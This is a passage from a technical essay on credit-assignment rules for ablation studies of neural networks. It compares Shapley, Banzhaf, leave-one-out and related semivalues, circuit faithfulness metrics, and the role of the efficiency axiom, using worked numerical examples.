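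Sampling errors also accumulate in this divisor, because absolute values can't cancel. Ghorbani and Zou's 17,216 filters share about 74 points, an average of 0.004 each, and their algorithm allows errors of 0.01. If every estimate were too high or too low by 0.01 at random, and all the true credits were near the average, the absolute values would sum to about 172 points instead of 74.

### The entropy of squared credits

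Dixit and colleagues square the credits to measure how evenly a network spreads its work. For credits c₁ to cₙ, their index of distributed computation is

D = −(1/log n) Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, with pᵢ = cᵢ² / Σ cⱼ².

The sum is the entropy of the squared shares, and dividing by log n keeps the index between 0 and 1. The index is 0 if one component has all the credit and 1 if all the credits are equal in magnitude. Squaring prevents positive and negative credits from cancelling, but gives a harmful neuron the same weight as an equally helpful one.

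The index fell as digit classifiers grew from 5 to 200 hidden neurons, and it fell furthest in networks trained with a penalty on large weights. Ablation supports this finding. Removing the 40 neurons with the highest credits from a 200-neuron network lowered accuracy to chance if it had been trained with the penalty, but only to 50% if it had not.

The formula contains neither v(N) nor v(∅), so a small or negative total can't inflate the index. The index still depends on a reference score, because the credits do. In the three-component network it is 0.53, 0.56 and 0.61 at d = 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. For the cat-and-dog classifier on the test with 70 cats, it is 0.76 if the broken network outputs "dog" and 0.99 if it outputs "cat". At 0.99 the classifier would be called almost perfectly distributed, although only the default answer has changed.

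Dixit and colleagues also compared digits and found the highest index for 9 and the lowest for 1, which they attribute to the more complex shape of the 9. The broken network's default answer could also affect this comparison. The credits sum to zero or slightly less for the default digit, as they did for cats, and to the intact network's accuracy for any other digit, but the index does not show this difference. Dixit and colleagues trained each configuration ten times, so the default answer may have been spread over several digits.

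The index also depends on the number of components. Adding a dead neuron to the three-component network at d = 0.5 lowers the index from 0.56 to 0.44, because log n rises and nothing else in the formula changes. This is reasonable for measuring how much of a network's capacity is in use, but it makes comparisons between networks of different sizes harder to interpret.

### How much of a model a circuit recovers

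Research on circuits uses the same divisor as efficiency, v(N) − v(∅), but applies it to one coalition instead of to a component's average. The normalized faithfulness of a circuit C in a full model M is

(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m(C) is the score when everything outside the circuit is ablated and m(∅) is the score when everything is. A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model gets 0, and one that matches the full model gets 1.

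In the three-component network, the circuit {A, B} scores 0.90 and the full model scores 0.95. The circuit's faithfulness is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 if m(∅) is 0.5, and 0.05/0.10 = 0.50 if m(∅) is 0.85. The circuit scores 5 points below the full model in both cases, but this gap is a ninth of the full model's gain over m(∅) in the first case and half of it in the second.

Faithfulness also differs from the sum of the members' Shapley shares. At d = 0.5, A alone has a faithfulness of zero because the network can't run with only A, but A's Shapley share is 59.3%.

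*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this formula for circuits in a small language model, Pythia-70M, that choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are". The components were mostly features, which are interpretable directions in the model's activations found by a separately trained network. The paper used mean ablation, so m(∅) represents a model whose activations carry information about the kind of task but not about the particular sentence. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

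They measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, because the earliest layers respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words. So the fully ablated model presumably kept its first layers, and the percentages measure what the later layers add.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), which compares methods of finding circuits, made the formula a common standard. The score m is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the answer that would be correct for a contrasting input. The benchmark tests circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and plots faithfulness against size. One measure is the area under this curve, which rewards high-scoring circuits. The other is the area between the curve and 1, which penalizes circuits that score above the model as well as below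 it.

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75 on the second measure for nearly every model and task. They would score 0.75 if a random half of the connections recovered nothing and faithfulness then rose in a straight line to 1. So the typical mid-sized coalition in these models may be no better than the empty one.

This benchmark uses the model's response to the contrasting input as the reference state, so a useless circuit can receive half the full faithfulness score. Suppose the intact model prefers the correct answer by 3 logits on the original input and the other answer by 3 on the contrasting input. A circuit with no preference has a logit difference of 0, so its faithfulness is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 0.5.

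The formula remains in use. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) ranks new methods by the benchmark's areas, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applies the formula with averages as replacement values. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the gap. By that standard, {A, B} passes when m(∅) is 0.5 and fails when it is 0.85.

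### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that faithfulness depends on the ablation. It re-tests the circuit that earlier researchers found by hand for the Mary-and-John task. Those researchers divided the circuit's logit difference by the full model's, without subtracting a reference, and reported a faithfulness of 87%. Dividing by v(N) in this way is easier to defend for logit differences than for accuracy, since a logit difference of zero means that the model has no preference.

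Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and varied the test:

- Ablating connections instead of whole components gave much higher percentages.
- Resampled values gave lower percentages than averages.
- Ablating at every word position, instead of only the positions outside the circuit, also lowered the percentage.

Some combinations produced scores above 100% or below 0%. Ablating connections at specific positions, which best matches the original description of the circuit, gave a median score well above 100%.

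A circuit's faithfulness exceeds 100% when the components outside it lower the correct answer's score on balance. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives this explanation for its circuits of 20 neurons, whose faithfulness averages 1.01.

Even with a fixed ablation, the percentage depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 98%, while averaging the two percentages, 75% and 1,000%, gives 538%. Miller and colleagues found that averaging percentages gave substantially higher results in the real data, where some prompts reached tens of thousands of per cent. Dividing the averages is safer because it weights each prompt's percentage by the full model's logit difference on that prompt. But it can hide a circuit whose logit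 differences are far too large on some prompts and far too small on others.

They also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the correct circuit can be read from the program. In one of them, a connection carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which preserves it. Three automatic methods that relied on resampling seemed to make mistakes when judged against the zero-ablation circuit, but they found the resampling circuit perfectly. The same mismatch affects the 2025 benchmark, whose tests always use contrasting inputs. For GPT-2 on the Mary-and-John task, the area between a fast gradient-based method's curve and the ideal curve was 0.03 when the method searched with contrasting inputs, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with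 fitted constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since a search that resembles the test has an advantage.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced the most extreme scores to small denominators. They measured the distance of faithfulness from 1, which for one prompt about verb forms was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections but about 80 with a larger circuit. Across prompts, the huge distances occurred when the full model barely distinguished the two inputs. The unnormalized difference between circuit and model instead tended to be larger where the denominator was larger. The extreme scores therefore result from the division rather than from terrible circuits.

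Division is only part of the explanation. Wu and colleagues also found that when the model's response is weak, its connections contribute more evenly, so a circuit of fixed size leaves out a larger share of the response.

Negative denominators also occur. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2025) looks for the circuits behind a model's answers to individual multiple-choice questions. The score is the probability of the correct option minus the average probability of the wrong ones, and the reference is the score on a corrupted version of the question.

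| Question | Full model | Reference | Circuit | Faithfulness | Bounded version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.04 | −0.16 | 0.10 | 2.15 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.53 | −0.13 | −1.57 | 0.00 |

On question 2, the model does worse with the real question than with the corrupted one. The circuit does even worse, and this larger drop gives it a score of 132%.

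The bounded version in the last column divides the distance between circuit and model by the distance between model and reference, subtracts the result from 1, and replaces negative values with 0. Overshooting and undershooting the model by the same amount give the same score. The sign of the denominator doesn't affect the score, but its size does. The circuit for question 1 differs from its model by 0.14 and gets 0, while a circuit for question 3 with the same difference would get about 0.67.

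### Imposing the total afterwards

Dividing credits by their fixed total turns them into percentages. Credits with no fixed total can also be rescaled to sum to v(N) − v(∅). The usual example is the Banzhaf value, which gives all coalitions equal weight. In the three-component network at d = 0.5, the raw Banzhaf values are 0.2875 for A, 0.1375 for B and 0.0875 for C. They sum to 0.5125 rather than 0.45, so each is multiplied by 0.45/0.5125, giving 0.252, 0.121 and 0.077. Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, say this step is common in practice, and that many uses of such values, such as cleaning a dataset, need only the ranking.

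Scaling preserves symmetry, and null components still get zero, but additivity fails because the scaling factor depends on the game. In the switch-on game for the same network, which is worth 1 if the network works and 0 otherwise, the scaled Banzhaf values are 0.6 for A and 0.2 each for B and C. Suppose a second test adds 1 point whenever B is intact. A and C don't affect this test, so additivity requires their credits to stay the same and B's to rise to 1.2. Instead, A's credit rises to 0.667, C's rises to 0.222, and B's rises to only 1.111.

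A suitable rescaling factor may not exist. Suppose a network has three interchangeable components and scores 50 with none of them, 80 with any one, 60 with any two and 70 with all three. Each component then has a raw Banzhaf value of zero, so no factor can make the three values sum to the 20-point difference between the full and fully ablated networks.

One can also split the discrepancy equally among the components instead of scaling. Subtracting a third of the excess 0.0625 from each raw Banzhaf value gives 0.267, 0.117 and 0.067, which are exactly the Shapley values. The results always match with three components, but not always with more. Equal splitting preserves additivity and cannot fail by dividing by zero, but it violates the null-player axiom. A dead component D added to the network would receive a quarter of the correction, giving it a credit of −0.016 instead of 0. Funaki, Koriyama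 and Nakada (2025), in *A Characterization of Egalitarian and Proportional Sharing Principles*, study equal and proportional corrections for any rule that lacks efficiency, and derive both from axioms about the correction itself.

Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, split the remainder equally but exclude players that appear to be null. They developed their rule, ESENSC_rev2, for the input features of a model. For each player it averages the gain from adding the player to the empty coalition and the loss from removing it from the full one:

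eᵢ = ½[v({i}) − v(∅)] + ½[v(N) − v(N without i)].

A player for which both brackets are zero gets nothing. Every other player gets eᵢ plus an equal share of what remains of v(N) − v(∅). In the three-component network at d = 0.5, the averages are 0.225, 0.075 and 0.025, and adding equal shares of the remaining 0.125 gives the Shapley values again.

The rule needs only 2n + 2 scores. That is 104 for the 51 connections of the Space Invaders controller, while a thousand random orders would need up to 51,000. In tests on house prices with 8 to 16 features, the rule came about as close to exact Shapley values as a standard sampling method. Rules that divide the total in proportion to each player's solo gain did much worse. Hiraki and colleagues show why with two players whose solo gains are 10 and −9 and whose joint gain is 15. The solo gains sum to 1, so proportional division multiplies them by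 15 and assigns 150 and −135.

| Rule | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Banzhaf value, scaled | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Banzhaf value, equal correction | yes | yes | no | yes |
| ESENSC_rev2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

ESENSC_rev2 gives up additivity and also ignores every coalition of between 2 and n − 2 players, which creates a problem for networks with backups. Suppose that a network needs one of the duplicates P and P′ and one of the duplicates Q and Q′ to work. It scores 50 when broken, 90 when working, and 92 when working with a fifth component, Z. None of the four duplicates raises the score alone, and removing any one of them from the intact network doesn't lower it. ESENSC_rev2 therefore gives them zero and gives Z all 42 points. The Shapley value gives Z about 1 point and each duplicate about 10.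 Without Z, ESENSC_rev2 would have no component to give the 40 points to. Hiraki and colleagues prove that no rule with efficiency and the null-player property can divide the total in such a case using only the coalitions that ESENSC_rev2 uses, at least when the number of players isn't three.

They expect real data to avoid that extreme. Exact ties may well be rare among predicted house prices, but they occur easily when the score is accuracy on a finite test set, especially if the network is broken with only one component intact. The result is also sensitive to noise. If each duplicate's solo score moved slightly away from 50, all five components would share the remainder, and Z's credit would drop from 42 points to about 9.

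## Credit rules that drop the sum requirement

The three-component network's Banzhaf values needed rescaling only because they had to sum to 0.45. Without that requirement, the raw values can be used as they are, and so can the credits from many other rules. Game theorists took up such rules because the value of a role in a game can answer two different questions. Robert Weber's 1988 chapter *Probabilistic values for games* distinguishes dividing the players' wealth fairly from helping one player judge what taking part is worth. Shares of wealth should add up to the total, but players' estimates of their own prospects, perhaps based on private information, need not. Most ablation studies are closer to the second case, since a researcher who ablates a neuron usually wants to know how much it matters and has nothing to divide.

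### What the remaining axioms allow

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, worked out which rules remain once efficiency is gone. They call a rule a semivalue if it satisfies symmetry and linearity, which is additivity extended to weighted sums of score functions, as well as two further conditions:

- Monotonicity: if restoring a component never lowers the score of any coalition, whichever component it is, then no credit is negative.
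- Projection: if every component adds a fixed amount whatever else is intact, each gets exactly that amount.

For a network of n components, every such rule has the form

φᵢ = Σ qₛ mₛ(i),

where the sum runs from s = 0 to n − 1 and mₛ(i) is the average marginal contribution of component i to coalitions of s other components. The weights qₛ can't be negative and must sum to 1. Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, leave out monotonicity, so their version of the theorem also allows negative weights.

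The proof is mostly counting. Any score function is a constant plus a weighted sum of the simple functions w_R from the *Neuron Shapley* proof, under which the members of R get equal credits and the other components get nothing. A linear rule therefore depends on only n numbers, one for each size of R. The n averages mₛ are such rules, and none is a combination of the others, so every other rule must be a combination of these averages. Monotonicity then excludes negative weights, and projection makes the weights sum to 1. Dubey and colleagues assume that v(∅) is zero, but Li and Yu (2023), in *Robust Data Valuation with Weighted Banzhaf Values*, note that this assumption is easy to remove, because linearity and monotonicity already give every player zero when the score is constant.

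The Shapley value is the only semivalue that satisfies efficiency. In a network that scores 1 when at least k of its n components are intact and 0 otherwise, restoring a component changes the score only if exactly k − 1 others are intact. Each component's credit is therefore the total weight that the semivalue gives to coalitions of size k − 1. Efficiency requires the n equal credits to sum to 1, so this weight must be 1/n. Since k can be any number from 1 to n, every coalition size must have total weight 1/n, as in the Shapley value.

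Kwon and Zou showed that two semivalues with equal sums in every game are identical, and the same networks explain why. Requiring a particular sum in every game therefore determines all the weights. Anyone who gives up efficiency needs another reason for giving some coalition sizes more weight than others.

Semivalues have a fixed scale even though their credits have no required sum. The four elements in msapy's introductory example add 50, 100, 200 and −30 units whatever else is intact. Because all of an element's marginal contributions are equal, any weighted average of them gives the same number, so every semivalue returns 50, 100, 200 and −30. Kwon and Zou argue that efficiency is inessential because multiplying all Shapley values by a positive constant leaves the ranking unchanged, but the multiplied values are not semivalues. Doubling the Shapley values in this example would give 100,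 200, 400 and −60, which violates the projection axiom. A semivalue's sum can differ from v(N) − v(∅) only when components interact.

Dubey and colleagues also asked which rules work for any number of players, so that adding a null player doesn't change the other players' credits. Under every such rule, component i's credit is the average of what restoring it adds over many random draws. Each draw picks a number t between 0 and 1 from a fixed probability distribution, then keeps each of the other components with probability t. If t is uniformly distributed, the credit is the Shapley value. If t is always 1/2, it is the Banzhaf value, and if t is always 1, it is the leave-one-out value.

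Not every rule for a fixed number of components extends in this way. Li and Yu's example is a rule for three components that counts only contributions to coalitions of one. If a dead neuron is added as a fourth component, no set of non-negative weights keeps the original three credits unchanged. Li and Yu therefore call rules for a fixed number of components probabilistic values, and use semivalue only for those that extend.

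### The weight on the fully ablated network

All of these rules use v(∅) only to calculate a component's contribution to the empty coalition, so its weight in the component's credit is q₀. That weight is 1/n for the Shapley value, 1/2^(n − 1) for the Banzhaf value and zero for leave-one-out. The Space Invaders controller has 51 connections. If its unreported v(∅) changed from 0 to 175 and all other scores stayed fixed, every Shapley value would fall by 3.4 points and every Banzhaf value by less than a trillionth of a point. The leave-one-out values would not change.

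Default answers can still affect a rule with a small q₀, because other coalitions produce them too. In the three-component network, every non-functioning coalition scores d.

| Rule | Weight on v(∅) | A at d = 0.5 | B at d = 0.5 | C at d = 0.5 | Sum | Fall in A's credit as d rises from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 1/3 | 0.267 | 0.117 | 0.067 | 0.45 | 0.133 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 0.2875 | 0.1375 | 0.0875 | 0.5125 | 0.150 |
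| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.200 |

Leave-one-out, which ignores the empty coalition, makes A's credit depend most on the default score d. Removing A alone breaks the network, so A's leave-one-out value is 0.95 − d. The switch-on calculation works for every semivalue because all semivalues are linear and give no credit for a constant. A's switch-on share is 2/3 under Shapley, 3/4 under Banzhaf and 1 under leave-one-out.

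The leave-one-out values sum to 0.65, well over the 0.45 that the network gains over its default, because A needs B or C and the points they produce together count more than once. The cat-and-dog classifier's leave-one-out values are 0, 0 and 12, which sum to only 12 of its 42 points, because either duplicate makes up for the loss of the other. The gap between sum and total is informative here, and a rule with a fixed sum cannot show it. The gap is harder to interpret under the Banzhaf rule, which gives the classifier's neurons 18, 18 and 9, only 3 points more than the total.

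### Two arguments from data valuation

Machine-learning researchers first made a sustained case against efficiency in data valuation, where the players are training examples. Kwon and Zou argue that the sum of the credits may be neither sensible nor verifiable in practice, and that the axiom is harmful because it forces all coalition sizes to count equally. Adding one example barely changes a model already trained on many. In their simulations with 500 examples, the effect of adding an example became harder to distinguish from noise as the training set grew. They also mislabelled a random tenth of the examples in sets of 200. The marginal contributions of correctly labelled and mislabelled examples were clearly different in small training sets but overlapped beyond 150 examples.

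Kwon and Zou's remedy, Beta(α, β)-Shapley, draws t with a density proportional to t^(β − 1)(1 − t)^(α − 1). Beta(1, 1) is the ordinary Shapley value. Raising α gives more weight to small coalitions, while raising β gives more weight to large ones and moves the rule towards leave-one-out. They tested several versions on 15 classification datasets with a tenth of the labels flipped, treating examples with low credits as mislabelled. The average F1 score for finding the flipped labels was 0.458 with Beta(16, 1), 0.411 with the Shapley value and 0.178 with leave-one-out.

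Counting only what an example adds to one other example, the extreme case, didn't help. It gave 0.442, which Kwon and Zou attribute to models that failed to train on so little data. So non-functioning coalitions hurt the result even where small coalitions were generally the most useful.

In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) objected instead to noise. Training a neural network twice on the same data gives two different scores, and the difference can be much larger than the effect of a single example. They trained 50 models with an example and 50 without it. The signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.1 in most settings, for both small and large training sets. When they ranked 20 images of handwritten digits by Shapley value in separate runs, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.06.

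Wang and Jia then asked how much the scores must change before two examples swap ranks. They considered pairs where replacing one example with the other changes the score by at least τ on average at every coalition size. They call the smallest change that can reverse such a pair the safety margin. It is at most τ for leave-one-out and at most τ(n − 1) for Shapley. For Banzhaf it is τ·2^(n/2 − 1), the largest of any semivalue. Noise does the most harm when it affects the coalitions with the highest weights, and the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally.

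With 20 examples, the Banzhaf margin is 512τ and the Shapley margin is at most 19τ. The difference looks less dramatic given that the margin combines the changes in the scores of all coalitions, about a million in total. An error of τ/2 in every score is enough to reach 512τ. Still, Wang and Jia report that the Banzhaf value did better than Shapley, leave-one-out and Beta Shapley at detecting bad data and reweighting examples for deep networks.

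Li and Yu later showed that the plain Banzhaf value is not always the most stable choice. They tested weighted Banzhaf values, which fix t at some number other than 1/2. A weighted Banzhaf value often did best both at ranking data consistently and at finding wrong labels, but the best t varied between experiments.

### Ablated networks reverse the preference

Kwon and Zou's reason for preferring small coalitions does not apply to filters in a network. A model trained on a few examples usually has some predictive ability, but a few filters from a large network usually produce no meaningful output. Inception-v3 stops working after losing about a tenth of its filters, so measuring what a filter does in a working network requires coalitions with more than 90% of the filters.

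| Rule | Average share of players present | F1 for mislabelled data | Weight on coalitions with over 90% of the players, for a large network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(16, 1) | 6% | 0.458 | practically 0 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 20% | 0.451 | 0.01% |
| Shapley | 50% | 0.411 | 10% |
| Beta(1, 4) | 80% | 0.259 | 34% |
| Beta(1, 16) | 94% | 0.228 | 81% |
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0.178 | 100% |

Rules that were better at finding bad labels give less weight to versions of Inception-v3 that still function. Of the Beta rules in the table, Beta(1, 16) would probably suit this network best, although it did worst on the data task.

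The plain Banzhaf value also works poorly. If a coin toss decides whether to keep each of a network's 17,216 filters, 8,608 remain on average, and the number seldom differs from that by more than 200. Hardly any of these networks function, so restoring one filter would change almost nothing. Nearly every Banzhaf credit should therefore be close to zero, and so should their sum, although the intact network scores about 74 points higher than the ablated one. Any ranking of the filters would depend on how broken networks respond when a filter is restored.

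Wang and Jia's argument about noise is also much weaker here. Ablation does not retrain the network, so if the removed parts are replaced with zeros or fixed averages, a coalition gets the same score every time on the same test. Resampled values and arcade games do add randomness, but the experimenter can reduce it by repeating the test. The safety margin is also limited to pairs that differ at every coalition size. Swapping one filter for another in an Inception-v3 with half its filters missing presumably makes no difference, so τ would be close to zero for any pair of filters and the theorem would guarantee almost nothing.

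Networks trained with dropout may be an exception. Dropout at a rate of one half chooses which filters to disable exactly as the Banzhaf value does, so a network trained this way has been trained with this kind of damage throughout. The match is imperfect because standard dropout also scales up the remaining signals. Ghorbani and Zou's dropout-trained network still worked after losing almost half its filters, but only when the least valuable ones were removed first.

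For other networks, a weighted Banzhaf value with a high t avoids most of the broken coalitions. With t at 0.95, a typical coalition of Inception-v3 lacks about 860 filters, roughly half the number whose removal breaks the network. Li and Yu also provide a way to estimate the credits that uses each score for all 17,216 filters. Their method draws random coalitions, scores each one once, and subtracts the average score of the coalitions without filter i from the average score of those with it. In 1,000 coalitions each filter is missing only about 50 times, so the average without it is much less precise than the average with it.

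Their theory gives some support for a high t. It assumes that the noise in a coalition's score is a product of one random factor for every component, with variance a if the component is absent and b if it is present. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the most stable choice is

t = a/(a + b).

When smaller coalitions have noisier scores, a is larger than b and t should exceed 1/2. For example, if a is four times b, t should be 0.8. Scores of heavily damaged networks may well be noisier, but a default answer is a systematic effect rather than random noise, so an experimenter can't use the formula to choose t for a network.

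But a high t gives little credit to components that have backups. A component with k identical backups makes a difference only when all k are missing, which happens with probability (1 − t)^k. In the balanced cat-and-dog test, neurons A and B each get (1 − t)(30 + 12t) points, and C gets 12[1 − (1 − t)²]. C overtakes A and B once t exceeds 5/7. At t = 0.9 the credits are 4.1, 4.1 and 11.9, which resembles the result of the single lesions that made C look like the only neuron that matters. The choice of t is therefore a tradeoff between relying on broken networks and overlooking backups, and computing the credits at several values of t at least makes that tradeoff visible.

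Neuron Shapley already comes close to a rule of this kind because it truncates its runs. Li and Yu observe that truncated sampling gives a probabilistic value, up to a constant factor, if every run stops at the same point. If all runs on Inception-v3 stopped after 1,500 removals, that factor would be 1,500/17,216, or 0.087, and dividing all the credits by it would restore the scale. The actual stopping point varies with the scores, so a scaled probabilistic value only approximates the published credits, but it describes them better than efficiency does.

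### What a fixed total is good for

A known total makes a calculation easy to check. Comparing the credits with the total exposed the 0.3-point discrepancy in the worked example by Adamczewski and colleagues, for instance. But the contributions in each sampled order sum to v(N) − v(∅) exactly, so the credits pass after a single order, when most of them may still be far off. They also pass if the programmer enters a wrong v(∅) and uses the same number to verify the sum. Adding a dead neuron and checking that its credit is zero would catch the wrong v(∅), and this test works for every semivalue.

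Comparisons between networks make a stronger case for the sum requirement. Suppose one network has three components and another has ten, and each network scores 90 when intact and 50 if any component is ablated. The Shapley values sum to 40 points in both networks. The Banzhaf values sum to 30 in the smaller network and 0.8 in the larger, and the leave-one-out values sum to 120 and 400. A reader who took the Banzhaf or leave-one-out sums as measures of the networks' performance would be badly misled. A researcher also needs a fixed total to add up the credits of all attention heads and report the result as a percentage of the gain.

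Even so, a common total doesn't make individual credits comparable. In *Characterization of the Shapley–Shubik power index without the efficiency axiom*, Einy and Haimanko (2011) study the Shapley value as a measure of voting power. They point out that fixing total power at 1 is harmless within one voting body but may invalidate comparisons of a voter's power across bodies. In the two networks above, a component gets 13.3 points in the small network and 4 in the large one, although removing either component has the same effect.

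The case for efficiency is strongest when someone has to divide a payment. If three firms supply components A, B and C, and a customer pays $1,000 for every percentage point above the default score of 50, the customer owes $45,000. Paying the firms by raw Banzhaf value would require $51,250, and paying them by leave-one-out value would require $65,000. Here v(N) − v(∅) is an amount of money, and the contract has already set v(∅).

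A network has no payment to divide, so one objection to efficiency is that its economic rationale doesn't apply. Chang, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Rethinking Shapley Value for Negative Interactions in Non-Convex Games*, argue that the axiom presupposes players who choose to form the full group because cooperation benefits them. This makes sense in convex games, where a player's contribution never shrinks as others join, but neural networks are generally not convex. Restoring B to the cat-and-dog classifier reduces what A can add, and Chang and colleagues hold that a fixed total then undervalues both.

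They illustrate this with the input features of a model, using the function

max(x₁, x₂, x₃, 4x₄) + max(6x₅, 6x₆, 6x₇, 7x₈),

in which each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. Feature 8 can contribute 7 and feature 4 only 4, yet their Shapley values are 2.5 and 3.25, because feature 8 has three near-duplicates. Chang and colleagues rewrite the Shapley value as a player's solo gain plus a weighted sum of interactions with other players, and then discard all the negative interactions. Their rule gives features 8 and 4 credits of 7 and 4, and it has no fixed sum.

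Applied to the cat-and-dog classifier, the rule gives A and B 34 points each and leaves C at 8. The credit for A and B fairly describes what each duplicate could do without the other. But the rule depends even more on the fully ablated network than the Shapley value does, so dropping the sum requirement can make the reference problem worse. If v(∅) alone rises by a few points, A's credit falls by two thirds of the increase, compared with one third under Shapley, because the rule discards the negative interaction that would have offset part of the loss.

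The objection about the full group also has limited force. An engineer runs all the neurons together, so the intact network's gain over the reference is a measurable fact about the system in use, even though the neurons don't choose to cooperate. But the objection does remove the reason for thinking that each neuron is owed a part of that gain.

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, object that efficiency ties the credits to the performance of the full model, which may not be the best one available. For example, Ghorbani and Zou's gender classifier did better on the balanced faces without some of its filters. The credits for the full model sum to 34.9 points, but a subset of the filters can gain 41.7.

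High credits may also be a poor guide to which components to keep. Fryer and colleagues give an example with the same structure as the cat-and-dog classifier, where pruning C, the neuron with the lowest Shapley value, lowers accuracy from 92 to 80, while pruning A or B leaves it unchanged. Raw Banzhaf values rank the neurons in the same order and lead to the same mistake. Leave-one-out values avoid it for the first neuron removed, but they rate the duplicates A and B at zero, and removing both lowers accuracy to 50. This problem depends on which coalitions a rule counts, not on whether the credits have a fixed sum.

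### The Shapley value without assuming efficiency

Some game theorists have derived the Shapley value from axioms without assuming that the credits add up to a fixed total. If such axioms suited networks, the fixed sum would follow from them and would not need to be a separate requirement.

Roth (1977), in *The Shapley Value as a von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility*, treated the Shapley value as a measure of how attractive it is to play a game in a given role. The value equals the utility of playing exactly when the person is neutral towards both ordinary risk and what Roth calls strategic risk. Einy and Haimanko explain neutrality towards strategic risk for voting games. If four players must all agree, someone with this neutrality is indifferent between being one of the four and entering a lottery with a one-in-four chance of deciding alone and a three-in-four chance of having no influence.

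This condition sets the credit for being one of four indispensable components at 1/4, whereas the Banzhaf value would set it at 1/8 and leave-one-out at 1. The four credits of 1/4 add up to 1, so the condition in effect brings back a sum requirement as an attitude to risk. A person may have that attitude, but a filter has no attitude to risk, and it's unclear why an engineer should adopt one for it.

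Einy and Haimanko replace efficiency with a weaker condition, the gain-loss axiom. When one voting game replaces another and some player's power rises, at least one other player's power must fall. The axiom leaves open whose power falls and by how much. Together with symmetry, the null-player axiom and a version of additivity for voting games, it yields the Shapley value up to a constant factor. To fix that factor, Einy and Haimanko strengthen the null-player axiom so that a player who alone decides every vote gets a power of 1.

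Networks that work with at least k of n components show how the gain-loss axiom achieves this. By symmetry, all components of such a network get the same credit. If that credit were higher for k = 2 than for k = 1, switching from k = 1 to k = 2 would raise every component's credit and lower none, which the axiom forbids. The credit must therefore be the same for every k, so all coalition sizes get the same weight. The Banzhaf value breaks the axiom because, with three components, it gives each 1/4 if the network needs one of them and 1/2 if it needs two.

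For networks, the Banzhaf answer is arguably better in that example. If random damage disables each of the other components with a probability of one half, a component changes the outcome in a quarter of cases in the first network and in half of cases in the second, so all three components matter more in the second. A gain for one voter plausibly means a loss for another because voters compete for power, but components do not compete for importance. The gain-loss axiom therefore needs about as much justification as efficiency does.

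Einy and Haimanko also extend their result to games with any scores, using ordinary additivity. Casajus (2012), in *The Shapley value without efficiency and additivity*, gives a short proof of this extension. Suppose one network gains 40 points only if A and B are both intact, while in a second network A and B each add 20 points independently. In the second network each gets 20, since a component that always adds the same amount must be credited with that amount. In the first, A and B play equal roles, so they get equal credit. If each got more than 20, both would get more credit than in the second network and no component would get less. If each got less than 20, the reverse would hold. Neither is allowed, so each must get 20. Additivity extends the result to all other score functions.

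Casajus then replaces additivity with a condition on differences. If exchanging component i for component j changes each coalition's score by the same amount in one game as in another, the difference between the two components' credits must be the same in both games. With this change, the conditions determine the Shapley value for scores in general, but not for pass-or-fail tests. For those tests, one can halve all Shapley values, except in games that one component decides alone, and still satisfy every condition.

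For general games, the gain-loss axiom applies only when v(N) is the same before and after the change. This condition is enough in game theory, where v(∅) is set to zero, but a network needs a further restriction. On the test with 70 cats and 30 dogs, the classifier scores 92 with either default answer. If the default changes from "cat" to "dog", the credits of A and B each rise from 7 to 27 while C stays at 8, so two neurons gain and none loses. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom only when the score functions being compared have the same v(N) − v(∅), so even this derivation of the Shapley value requires a score for the fully ablated network.

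## The sum requirement as a constraint on an additive approximation

Credits can also serve as a forecast. Suppose someone wants to know how a network will score with certain parts missing, and will accept a rough answer from a very simple model:

predicted v(S) = b + Σ cᵢ,

where the sum runs over the components i in S. The intercept b is the prediction for the empty coalition. Each credit cᵢ is the amount by which the prediction rises when component i comes back, whatever else is intact. Real networks are rarely so simple. In the three-component network at d = 0.5, restoring A adds nothing to the empty coalition and 40 points to B, so no choice of four numbers predicts all eight scores, and one has to decide which errors to tolerate.

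Efficiency requires the additive model to predict two scores exactly. If b equals v(∅), the model predicts the empty network's score, and if the credits also sum to v(N) − v(∅), it predicts the intact network's score. Everyone wants the prediction for the intact network to be right, but the empty network's score may be meaningless.

### Exact at both ends

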